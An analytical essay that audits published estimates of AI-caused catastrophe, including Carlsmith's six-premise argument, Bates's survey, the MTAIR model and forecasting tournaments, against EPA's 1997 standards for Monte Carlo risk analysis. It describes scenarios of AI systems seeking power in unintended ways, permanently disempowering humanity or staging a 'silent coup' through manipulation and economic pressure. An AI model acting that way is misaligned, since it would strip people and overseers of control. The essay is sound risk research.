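# Auditing AI catastrophe estimates against EPA's standards for Monte Carlo analysis

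## What EPA asks of a probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment gives a range of possible results for a harm, with a probability for each part of the range, while an ordinary assessment gives one number. Under a policy dating from 1997, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution and chemicals, accepts probabilistic assessments if they meet eight conditions. EPA wrote these conditions for readers who must decide how far to rely on someone else's calculation. Several published works now estimate the chance that artificial intelligence causes a human catastrophe, and their readers are in a similar position, although the policy itself does not concern AI.

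If an agency's risk office received a figure such as "5% by 2070", its staff would probably ask what event the 5% refers to before arguing over whether it is too high. They would then ask for the arithmetic, with every input and its origin. They would also want to know which inputs affect the answer most, whether those inputs tend to be high or low together, how wide the range around 5% is, and whether a second run of the calculation gives the same answer. Nearly all of these requests appear in EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997), the EPA policy for short, and in the attached technical document, *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997).

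### Monte Carlo analysis on a small example

Take a village where each household drinks from its own polluted well. The dose a person receives is

dose = concentration × intake ÷ body weight

A 70-kilogram person who drinks 1.4 litres a day of water containing 10 micrograms of the pollutant per litre receives a dose of 10 × 1.4 ÷ 70 = 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per day. This is a point estimate, a single number with no distribution around it.

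Villagers differ in how much they weigh, how much water they drink and how contaminated their wells are. The analyst therefore replaces each input with a distribution, which describes the values the input can take and how often it takes them. A computer draws one concentration, one intake and one weight at random, calculates the dose, stores it, and repeats this thousands of times. The stored doses form the output distribution. This method, called Monte Carlo analysis, dates from the 1940s, and cheap desktop computers later made it practical for ordinary risk assessors.

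We can treat the three inputs as independent and lognormal (a skewed bell curve that cannot go below zero), with medians of 10, 1.4 and 70 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. The median dose is still 0.20, but the 95th percentile, the dose that 95% of the results fall below, is 0.60. So one villager in twenty receives at least three times the median dose, which the point estimate does not show.

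A cautious analyst without a simulation might try to estimate a high-end dose by combining the 95th percentile for concentration (22.8), the 95th for intake (2.7) and the 5th for weight (50.4). This gives a dose of 1.22, which is well above the 95th percentile because only about one villager in 290 receives that much. In a real case described in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998), New Jersey regulators used upper-bound values for three exposure factors and put the risk from chloroform in soil at 8.3 in a million, while a Monte Carlo analysis put the 95th percentile at 0.95 in a million. But Poulter also cites work at a hazardous waste site where point estimates made under EPA's guidance were close to the 95th percentile. The size of the distortion depends on how many extreme values the analyst multiplies together, and the same arithmetic applies to a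 chain of multiplied probabilities.

A distribution can represent variability or uncertainty, and EPA wants analysts to keep the two separate. Variability means real differences between members of a population. Weighing every villager would describe the spread of weights better but would not reduce it. Uncertainty means lack of knowledge, which more study may reduce. If the whole village shared one well that nobody had tested properly, the same curve for concentration would represent uncertainty about a single number. The 95th percentile of the output separates the most exposed 5% of villagers from the rest when they have separate wells, but with one shared well it mixes differences between people with uncertainty about the water and has no clear interpretation. Analysts can separate the two by nesting one simulation inside another, so that the outer loop draws a possible value for the unknown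 concentration and the inner loop draws people.

EPA also divides uncertainty by its source. Parameter uncertainty comes from measurement and sampling errors, model uncertainty from an equation that simplifies too much or has the wrong structure, and scenario uncertainty from an incomplete or mistaken description of the situation. Taking more samples from the well would reduce only parameter uncertainty.

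*Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014), a white paper from EPA's Risk Assessment Forum, treats distributions for variability as relative frequencies and distributions for uncertainty as degrees of belief. The probability of a single future event, such as an AI catastrophe, can only be a degree of belief, because there is no population of such events to count.

### The eight conditions

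Under the EPA policy, Monte Carlo analysis and similar techniques can be viable tools "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". The policy sets no threshold for "adequate" or "credible", so much is left to the reviewer's judgment. This requirement is separate from the eight conditions that follow it. An assessor could document every input perfectly, satisfy all eight conditions on paper, and still fail because the inputs were guesses.

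In plain words, the conditions tell the assessor to do the following.

1. Write a "problem formulation" section that gives the purpose and scope, the questions the assessment tries to answer, and a well-defined endpoint (the harm to be measured). Discuss fully any group the assessment covers that is unusually exposed or unusually easy to harm, such as children.
2. Document the models, the data, the software and every assumption with a significant effect on the result, where a reader can easily find them. Discuss how well the data represent the population under study. Supply enough for an outsider to reproduce the results independently.
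3. Report sensitivity analyses, which measure how far the output moves when an input changes, and spend the probabilistic effort on the inputs that matter.
4. Discuss whether any inputs have moderate to strong correlations or dependencies, account for these in the calculation, and show their effect on the output.
5. Show every input and output distribution in tables and graphs, with point estimates of interest such as the mean and the 95th percentile marked. Justify the choice of each distribution. Keep variability and uncertainty apart where possible.
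6. Report how stable the middle and the upper tail of the output are as a matter of computation.
7. Give the point-estimate calculation as well, if possible, and explain how its data, assumptions and models compare with those of the probabilistic version.
8. Align the exposure estimate with the toxicity figure that goes with it. Some toxicity figures have a body weight or an exposure period built in, and an exposure worked out on other assumptions would not match.

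Only conditions 5 and 7 contain the word "possible", so an assessor who cannot separate variability from uncertainty, or cannot produce a point estimate, can still comply. Condition 4 has no such exception, so an assessor who suspects a strong dependence has to deal with it.

EPA also states that the spirit and conditions of its Monte Carlo policy apply equally to other methods of analysing variability and uncertainty. This matters because some AI catastrophe estimates come from multiplying a handful of probabilities and others from pooling survey answers, with no simulation in either case.

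### The principles behind the conditions

The attached document contains 16 principles of good practice, which grew out of a workshop in May 1996. For most of the conditions, EPA notes which principles it drew on.

| Condition | Principles | What the principles add |
|---|---|---|
| 2, documentation | 4, 5, 6, 11 | Justify any stand-in data; sample soundly, with care at the extremes; be explicit about expert judgement; show all the formulas |
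| 3, sensitivity | 1, 2 | Test early which inputs matter, then restrict probabilistic treatment to those |
| 4, dependence | 1, 14 | Try out suspected dependencies early; discuss them in the report |
| 5, distributions | 3, 7, 8, 10, 12, 13 | Let data guide the choice of distribution; track variability and uncertainty separately; admit what the analysis leaves out; provide graphs |
| 6, stability | 9 | Check that the results settle as the number of draws grows |
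| 7, point estimates | 15 | Show where the point estimate falls on the output distribution |

Conditions 1 and 8 have no principle listed for them, and principle 16, on fitting the presentation to the audience, supports no condition. Four of the principles need more explanation because they apply when data are insufficient.

Principle 6 covers expert judgement. An analyst may turn experts' views into a distribution for an input, or use them to choose alternative plausible scenarios and analyse each one separately. Either way, the analyst should be very explicit about using judgement. EPA accepts that every exposure assessment involves some judgement, and considers it particularly useful for identifying inputs that deserve more data. It is concerned that distributions based wholly or mainly on opinion may be considerably biased, and that readers may mistake them for measurements if they are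 not clearly labelled. If such a distribution appreciably affects the outcome, the analyst must highlight this in the discussion of uncertainty.

EPA's Region III office was stricter. In *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, it asked for a work plan before anyone ran a simulation, expected analysts to use published literature and site data wherever possible, and allowed professional judgement "only as a last resort". An estimate based entirely on judgement could be considered under principle 6 if the analysts were open about that, but it would have been at a disadvantage in Region III from the start.

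Principle 9 is about numerical stability, or whether the mean, variance and percentiles of the output stop changing as the number of random draws increases. In the village example, the standard error of the 95th percentile is about 14% with 100 draws and about 1.4% with 10,000. The median's standard error is smaller, at roughly 8% and 0.8%. EPA advises using more draws than seem necessary, repeating the simulation on separate stretches of random numbers, and recording the seeds (the starting values that let another person regenerate the same draws).

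If the tails of the output are still unstable, the assessor should look at the tails of the inputs, where the analyst typically has the least information. EPA therefore advises analysts to collect data that cover the extremes and to discuss in writing how good that information is. The written discussion seems more important for an estimate built on opinion, because a computer can calculate the 95th percentile of a guess to four digits even if the guess is poor.

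Under principle 10, the assessor accepts that no analysis can characterise every uncertainty in its data and models. The assessor must look for the full range of uncertainties that bear on the result, include them in numbers or words, and disclose which ones the analysis represents and which it does not. Where objective measures do not exist, EPA allows a qualitative treatment, such as ranking the sources of uncertainty by importance. It adds that Bayesian methods, which treat probability as degree of belief and update it on evidence, can sometimes bring in subjective information. This passage probably gives more leeway than any other in the document to anyone estimating an unprecedented event, though they must still list what they left out.

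Principle 14 concerns dependence, the tendency of two uncertain inputs to be high or low together. The village calculation assumed none. If heavier people also drink more, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of weight and intake, part of the spread cancels and the 95th percentile falls from 0.60 to 0.54. If instead the households with the dirtiest wells drink the most, with the same correlation, the 95th percentile rises to 0.75. The median stays at 0.20 in all three cases, so it does not show the effect of dependence.

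For this reason, EPA tells assessors to consider dependence among the inputs that most affect the result, especially when they are interested in the high end. If assessors suspect a dependence but lack the data to measure it, EPA says they should rerun the analysis under a range of assumed dependencies, rather than just assuming independence, and report how much the findings change.

### Limits of the yardstick

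The policy does not bind anyone outside EPA, and it binds EPA only loosely. EPA states that the policy creates no legal rights or obligations, that it is not a binding norm, and that departures from it are not a legitimate reason to delay the agency's decisions. Even a pesticide assessment that fails a condition therefore faces no automatic consequence.

EPA's policy recommends a tiered approach, in which the assessor starts with a simple calculation and moves to a more complex one only if the decision requires it. A Monte Carlo simulation may be unnecessary where a deliberately pessimistic screening calculation already shows the risk to be well below the level of concern, or where the clean-up is cheap. It may be worth doing where the screening result exceeds that level, or where action is costly and the case for it is marginal. On this view, multiplying six single-number probabilities is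 an acceptable first tier.

A screening estimate that puts the chance of a human catastrophe at 5% is unlikely to end the inquiry. The EPA white paper's example of an ordinary point estimate is a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000. A 5% chance is 5,000 times as large, and the outcome is far worse. The comparison is rough, since the cancer figure concerns a single person and the catastrophe figure a whole society.

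The policy's largest exclusion is human dose-response evaluation, which links the amount of exposure to the chance or severity of harm. In 1997 most probabilistic work on human health dealt only with exposure, and EPA decided not to apply the policy to human dose-response until further study. The policy covers all parts of ecological assessments, including dose-response.

An estimate of AI catastrophe seems to resemble the part of risk assessment that the policy excludes more than the part it includes, since so much of the argument is over whether powerful AI systems would do the harm at all. This is a fair objection to applying the policy itself, but a weaker one to using its conditions as a yardstick. Reproducing a calculation or testing its dependencies is the same task whatever the quantity, and EPA was willing to apply the conditions to dose-response in wildlife.

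EPA also did not keep to the exclusion in its later practice. In its 2014 white paper, EPA prescribes no single method and interprets the 1997 policy as one that "does not rule out probabilistic health effects analyses". The appendix has 16 case studies, 11 on human health and 5 on ecology. In one, EPA asked experts about the relationship between fine particles in the air and human deaths, which is a dose-response question. Another used experts' judgements on sea-level rise from climate change. EPA therefore has precedent for using probabilities that come from experts, including on a long-range question about the planet. In the white paper, EPA also warns decision makers to watch for misuse and obfuscation in how analysts present probabilistic results.

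### Where the policy stands in 2026

As far as EPA's public record shows, the 1997 policy is still in place. EPA hosts it on a web page last updated on 1 August 2025. EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment White Paper and Supporting Documents* page still offers the 2014 paper and credits the policy with the growing role of probabilistic methods at the agency.

In 1997 EPA gave much of the policy's follow-up work, including possible new guidelines, to its Office of Research and Development. The agency began reassigning that office's scientists in September 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026). Borst's *EPA to formally shutter research branch* reported in February 2026 that EPA would close the office and move the remaining staff in March.

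Responsibility for risk assessment has also shifted. In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), told the agency's regulatory offices to carry out all the steps themselves, including the hazard and dose-response work that a central programme used to do. Fotouhi argues, in part, that stacking cautious assumptions, as in the village example, can produce a "safe" level far below what occurs in nature. The memo cites criticism that EPA's value for the sterilising gas ethylene oxide was at least 10,000 times lower than levels found naturally in the human body. Monte Carlo analysis is largely meant to expose the effect of stacked assumptions, but the memo does not mention the 1997 policy.

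On 23 May 2025 the president added to these rules with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which sets nine tenets for federal science, including that it be reproducible and "communicative of error and uncertainty". Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, with source code where applicable, subject to exceptions for security, privacy and business secrets. Staff who use science in a decision must document the uncertainties, including how uncertainty propagates through any model. The order applies to federal agencies and their employees and, like the EPA policy, gives outsiders no enforceable rights.

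One clause of the order applies directly to small probabilities of large harms. Staff must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action. The order doesn't define "highly unlikely" numerically. Its examples are a climate scenario that assumes more coal burning than the recoverable reserves would allow, and a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that officials themselves believed was very likely wrong. In both, the objection is that agencies relied on a worst case without giving due weight to its low likelihood. A figure such as "5% by 2070" at least states the likelihood openly, but whether an agency could act on it would depend on how broadly officials interpret "otherwise pertinent".

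In June 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance that uses "replicability" for getting the same result again with the same methods, and "reproducibility" for reaching consistent results by several different methods (OSTP, 2025). When EPA asked in 1997 for enough information to let others reproduce an analysis, it meant what OSTP calls replicability. An AI estimate could easily meet that requirement with a spreadsheet that anyone can rerun, even if other methods gave quite different figures.

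OSTP also asks for quantitative measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals or sensitivity analyses, and tells agencies to discourage extrapolation well beyond the data, especially in regulation. For an event with no precedent, this is harder to meet than any of the eight conditions, and it is closer in spirit to the 1997 proviso about adequate data.

How EPA will apply all this is still unsettled. In *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), published in January, EPA says it strives to release data, code and models, and uses sensitivity and scenario analyses to communicate uncertainty. EPA's second *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), which covers the period to 31 January 2026, describes the compliance metrics and general staff training as still in development. Neither the order nor the OSTP guidance covers dependence between inputs or numerical stability,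 so the 1997 conditions remain the stricter standard for checking a calculation line by line.

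## The estimates under audit and how they are marked

Published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity's future differ enormously. In a post comparing several of them, Hadshar lists one of 0.0005% and another of 10%, both for the period to 2120. The two define the outcome differently, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a 20,000-fold gap.

Five estimates have enough published data or calculations behind them to audit, and they fall into two types. A premise model multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all occur, with each probability conditional on the earlier steps. A forecast aggregate is a single figure, usually a median, that summarises many people's direct answers to one question. The three premise models use much the same chain of steps, and one organisation produced both forecast aggregates. Agreement among the five would therefore be weaker evidence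 than agreement among five unrelated studies.

### Three estimates built on one argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out an argument in six premises, gave each one a probability and multiplied the probabilities. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (hacking or scientific research, for example), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by acquiring power over people.

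| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
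| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 reduce the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to build systems that behave well in practice and how often a badly behaved system would look good enough to deploy. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the disempowerment of everyone.

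He rounded the product to 5% and thought he might add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that do not fit the premises. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A shorter version of the argument, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not say which premises had changed. He could have reached that figure, for example, by raising premise 3 alone from 40% to 78%, or by raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh. The first change would mean that the technical problem is far harder than he first thought, while the second would mean that everything is slightly worse. Because the note gives no calculation for the new figure, an auditor can check only the original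 5%.

This estimate belongs in the audit mainly because the other premise models depend on it. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) searched two online forums where people discuss AI risk, looking for any model with explicit steps and a probability for each. Bates found eleven: Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it that supplied new numbers without seriously changing the structure.

Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The contest asked about the risk once someone has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, so Bates dropped the first premise and removed the 2070 deadline. Bates then surveyed 42 people from communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as fully or marginally expert.

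The survey also had a new step, the probability that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. Bates added it because Carlsmith's chain, in Bates's view, did not separate misuse from loss of control. This seems to be a misreading, since Carlsmith states in a footnote that he leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers people in the wrong ways. The average answers to the six questions were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. Without the 62.5% for the new step, the product would be about 30%.

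Bates then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord developed in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each run, a spreadsheet picks one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplies the six answers. A run that drew 95%, 80%, 60%, 90%, 60% and 95% would give 23%. If the fifth draw were 10% instead, the run would give 4%, and higher answers to the other questions could not make up the difference because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

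Across 5,000 runs, about half the results were below 3% and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure is the geometric mean of these results, 1.6%, although other modellers dispute that choice of average. A geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the values together and taking a root, so very small values lower it a lot. When the same respondents answered the overall question directly, their average was 23.2%.

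This estimate is probably the closest of the five to what EPA had in mind in 1997, because it has a distribution for each input, random draws and an output distribution. It also frankly lists weaknesses in the survey. For example, some questions were ambiguous, and respondents read the word "alignment" in different ways.

The last premise model comes from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. Open Philanthropy had asked AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The project put these into an interactive model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). The model runs in Analytica, a program that displays a calculation as a diagram of linked boxes. Anyone can open a box to see its formula, or replace the reviewers' probabilities with their own.

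The median result among the reviewers is 9.15%. Individual results vary widely, and a few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided the problem. The project also fitted a curve to the spread of reviewers' answers on each premise, so each input became a distribution over possible values of the probability.

In the project's published example, about half of the output lies below 1% and about a tenth lies above 15%. The median of about 1% is well below the reviewers' 9.15%, probably partly because the model draws each premise independently, which lets it combine one reviewer's high answer with another's low one.

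The MTAIR model has no official estimate. Users can add "outside view" considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology, and the output depends on how much they let these count against Carlsmith's argument. Two auditors would have to agree on these settings before comparing results. The reviewers' median is the closest thing to a headline figure. The model is worth including because it applies many people's numbers to Carlsmith's structure and models disagreement among experts as a quantity.

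### Two aggregates of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute recruited superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects.

Sources differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a total of 170, half of them superforecasters. Hadshar and the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* both give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The figure of 80 superforecasters cannot be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 answering the AI questions. Someone probably swapped the two numbers, since 89 superforecasters and 80 experts give the same total of 169.

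The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. In the later stages, the institute brought the two groups together to share what they knew and try to persuade each other. Teams wrote up their reasoning, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants for accuracy, so on long-range questions they also predicted what other participants would say, and the institute rewarded them for getting that right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

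The table gives the median forecasts for AI. Extinction here means a population below 5,000, and catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
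| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The AI experts' figure for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100. Only 29 or 30 AI experts answered these questions. For catastrophes from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

The tournament is a good test case because its organisers carefully planned and extensively documented the elicitation (the procedure for getting probabilities out of people). Other forecast aggregates are unlikely to do much better on procedure. The tournament's age is a drawback, since participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022 and their forecasts underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

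The current aggregate comes from the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions in each wave. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the answers but does not state how many people responded.

Wave 9 used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 10% of people dying within five years, but asked about it under different scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The figures are 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030. The institute describes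 the difference as roughly fivefold, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimates differ by a factor of more than twelve.

There is no single figure here to compare with Carlsmith's 5%. To get one, a reader has to assign a probability to each scenario. Assigning 20% to the rapid scenario and 80% to the slow one gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, while even odds give 6%. These results are rough because the calculation ignores everything between slow and rapid, and because combining a group's median answers, unlike combining one person's probabilities, may not give the group's median overall estimate.

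The panel also answered questions about catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share falls to about 30%.

Another question concerned a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. This question is useful to an auditor, even though the event would not be a human catastrophe, because people may find out within a decade or two whether the forecasters were right.

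The difference between the tournament's 12% for AI experts and the panel's 10% and 2% doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Experts in the tournament gave one overall probability, while those on the panel gave conditional ones, and the two groups may differ as well. Wave 9 is still the estimate to use for what forecasters think now, because the other four date from between 2021 and 2023. Their methods are as open to inspection as before, but their numbers are no longer a guide to current opinion.

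| Estimate | Whose probabilities | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | One author's | About 5% by 2070, later above 10% |
| Bates, 2022 | 42 survey respondents' | 1.6% as a geometric mean, or 18.7% from average answers, with no deadline |
| MTAIR model, 2023 | Those of Carlsmith's reviewers | Median of 9.15%, with a deadline the user can change |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters' and about 30 AI experts' | Extinction by 2100: 0.38% and 3% |
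| Expert AI Panel, Wave 9, 2026 | AI experts' (superforecasters and the public also took part) | Catastrophe by 2100: 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |

### The four marks

Nobody appears to have published an audit of these estimates against EPA's conditions, or against any other regulator's. The closest equivalents are ordinary reviews. Open Philanthropy commissioned some for Carlsmith's report, and Bates criticised the report's treatment of uncertainty as unsystematic. The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, published a review of the tournament report. Its evaluators wanted more statistical inference, and an AI-assisted comparison by the Unjournal suggests that the later journal version did not fully provide it. Such reviews can go deeper than a checklist, but each reviewer chooses what to examine, so it is hard to compare estimates.

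The four marks under EPA's conditions apply to an estimate's file, meaning everything public about it: the report, data, code, question wording and list of contributors.

- Met: the file contains what the condition asks for, in a form that an outsider can use.
- Not met but achievable: something is missing, but the authors or someone else could supply it with more work.
- Cannot be met: no amount of work could supply what is missing before the event has either happened or failed to happen.
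- Does not apply: the condition concerns something that has no counterpart in the estimate.

Carlsmith's missing premise values from May 2022 are a simple case of "not met but achievable", because he could publish them in an afternoon. Nobody could compile a record of how often societies that build very powerful AI lose control of it, so a condition that depended on one would get "cannot be met". In less obvious cases, a gap counts as achievable if willing authors with an unlimited budget could fill it, even if nobody would pay for the work in practice, which makes the scheme fairly lenient.

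The marking is also lenient because several of EPA's conditions require only a discussion, and an honest one satisfies them even when it makes the estimate look weak. Carlsmith admits that his central figure moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. That instability is a good reason to distrust the figure, but admitting it counts in his favour where EPA asks for openness about uncertainty.

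Some conditions contain several requirements. Condition 5, for instance, covers both how an assessor displays the distributions and why the assessor chose them. When an estimate meets only some of a condition's requirements, each requirement needs its own mark, because a single mark would hide which ones it met.

Condition 3 concerns how far the output moves when an input changes. This is harder to assess for forecast aggregates, because a median of direct answers has no formula with inputs in it. An analyst can still check how the median moves when different people supply the answers. EPA extended the spirit of its conditions to other methods of analysing uncertainty, which supports applying Condition 3 here, although one could argue that the lack of a formula makes it inapplicable.

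Hadshar reports a check of this kind. Among the AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' views, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Only five people were in that group, so the result is fragile, but it shows that the check is possible. The mark "Does not apply" should therefore be rare, and the lack of a formula does not by itself justify it.

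Each mark is a judgement, not a finding by EPA, and a reader who disagrees can go back to the file.

### What does not carry over

Condition 8, which requires the exposure estimate to match the toxicity figure, is marked "does not apply" for all five estimates. In the village with polluted wells, suppose a health agency set a limit of 7 micrograms of the pollutant per litre of water, based on a 70-kilogram adult who drinks 2 litres a day. At the limit, that adult receives 7 × 2 ÷ 70 = 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per day. A 15-kilogram child who drinks 1 litre of the same water receives 7 × 1 ÷ 15 = 0.47, more than twice as much. An assessor who applied the limit to children without adjusting it would understate their risk, which is the mistake Condition 8 is meant to catch.

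None of the AI estimates has a dose or a toxicity figure. Treating AI capability as the exposure and loss of control as the response would stretch the analogy. No one has a unit for that kind of exposure, and Carlsmith's premises do not require one.

Combining numbers from different sources can still lead to a similar mistake. A reader might multiply Carlsmith's 65% for the arrival of APS systems by 2070 by the 18.7% that Bates obtained for catastrophe once AGI exists, and report a 12% risk by 2070. The two figures concern different kinds of AI, and the 18.7% has no deadline, so the product does not describe any event that either author asked about. Condition 1 already covers this problem by requiring a well-defined endpoint, so there is no need to reinterpret condition 8.

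Most of the language in condition 1 about unusually exposed groups also does not apply to human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of roughly all humanity, because those outcomes would affect everyone or nearly everyone.

An event that kills more than 10% of people is different, since up to nine in ten might survive and the deaths could fall mainly on certain countries or age groups. The panel's smaller event differs even more, since it might affect only a single city. In each case, the forecasters gave one probability for the whole world. The institute could ask who would be harmed, so the mark for these outcomes is "not met but achievable". The omission matters little to a reader who wants only the overall risk.

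Other parts of the conditions also apply to the AI estimates, but with a different meaning. Under condition 2, the data must represent a population, which for the village is the people who drink the water. The data behind the AI estimates are opinions, so condition 2 calls for discussing whether the 42 respondents in Bates's survey, or the 30 or so AI experts in the tournament, resemble the wider group whose views they are meant to represent.

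The meaning of variability changes more. Villagers receive different doses, whereas forecasters who answer 1% and 20% are disagreeing about one future. The spread of their answers is therefore a sign of uncertainty, even though it looks just like the spread of doses when graphed.

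## Is the question defined well enough?

Condition 1 requires a purpose, a scope and endpoints that are "well defined", but EPA gives no test for that phrase. A workable test is whether two people who had all the facts would agree on whether the event had happened. They could determine by counting whether more than 10% of the world's population had died within five years, but they could agree on every fact about the year 2100 and still disagree about whether humanity had lost most of its potential.

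All five estimates earn "met" for purpose and scope, which vary far less than their endpoints. Carlsmith mainly wanted to set out his argument so that people could disagree about it productively, rather than to defend a specific number. Bates limited the essay to one kind of risk, an out-of-control AGI that permanently disempowers humanity. The MTAIR team built its model to help people on opposite sides of the debate compare assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament partly to learn whether forecasters who are accurate on short-range questions are also accurate on long-range ones, and it used the panel's scenarios to estimate how much risk rapid AI progress adds.

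| Estimate | Outcome | Date | Causes included | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Roughly all of humanity permanently loses power, and this is an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, but not people misusing AI | None |
| Bates | The same | No deadline | AGI out of control, but not AGI that someone deliberately gives a catastrophic task | Someone has invented AGI |
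| MTAIR model | The same | The user decides; in practice 2070 | As for Carlsmith | None |
| Tournament, extinction | Population falls below 5,000 | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Anything AI causes | None |
| Tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Anything AI causes | None |
| Panel, Wave 9 | Over five years, more than 10% of those living when the period began die | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Anything AI directly causes | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |

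Carlsmith's outcome and the tournament's catastrophe overlap, but each includes events the other excludes. If AI systems took over every government and army but left everybody alive, the event would fit Carlsmith's outcome but neither of the tournament's outcomes. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, and governments then recovered, the event would probably count for the tournament but not for Carlsmith. His 5% and the tournament experts' 3% for extinction could therefore come from people who hold the same views about AI.

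### Why Carlsmith left his premises loose

Carlsmith says his premises are not precise enough to "forecast" in the sense relevant to prediction markets, where someone must eventually declare each bet won or lost. He encourages others to write stricter versions, but warns that overly precise ones can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios".

Premise 4 supports his point, even though its threshold of $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars makes it look like the most precise of the six. A comment under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model found that the threshold fitted some scenarios badly. In a silent coup, for instance, AI systems would gain power mostly through manipulation and economic pressure and might cause very little damage. Participants also discussed whether money spent defending against AI should count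 towards the $1 trillion.

A forecaster who applied the threshold strictly would have to exclude silent coups at premise 4, and therefore from the final estimate. If silent coups made up a fifth of a 5% risk, the strict reading would lower the estimate to 4%, although the danger would be the same.

Carlsmith defends his loose wording on the grounds that one person can keep a consistent interpretation in mind from the first premise to the last. He concedes that two people who disagree about a premise may not be discussing the same thing, but he considers the overall question of permanent disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous. This seems a reasonable defence of his own 5%. It works less well for Bates's simulation, which multiplies one respondent's answer about alignment by another's answer about disempowerment. If the two respondents interpret the questions differently, the product doesn't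 answer any question that either of them considered. The MTAIR model has the same problem when it draws each premise's probability from the spread of reviewers' answers.

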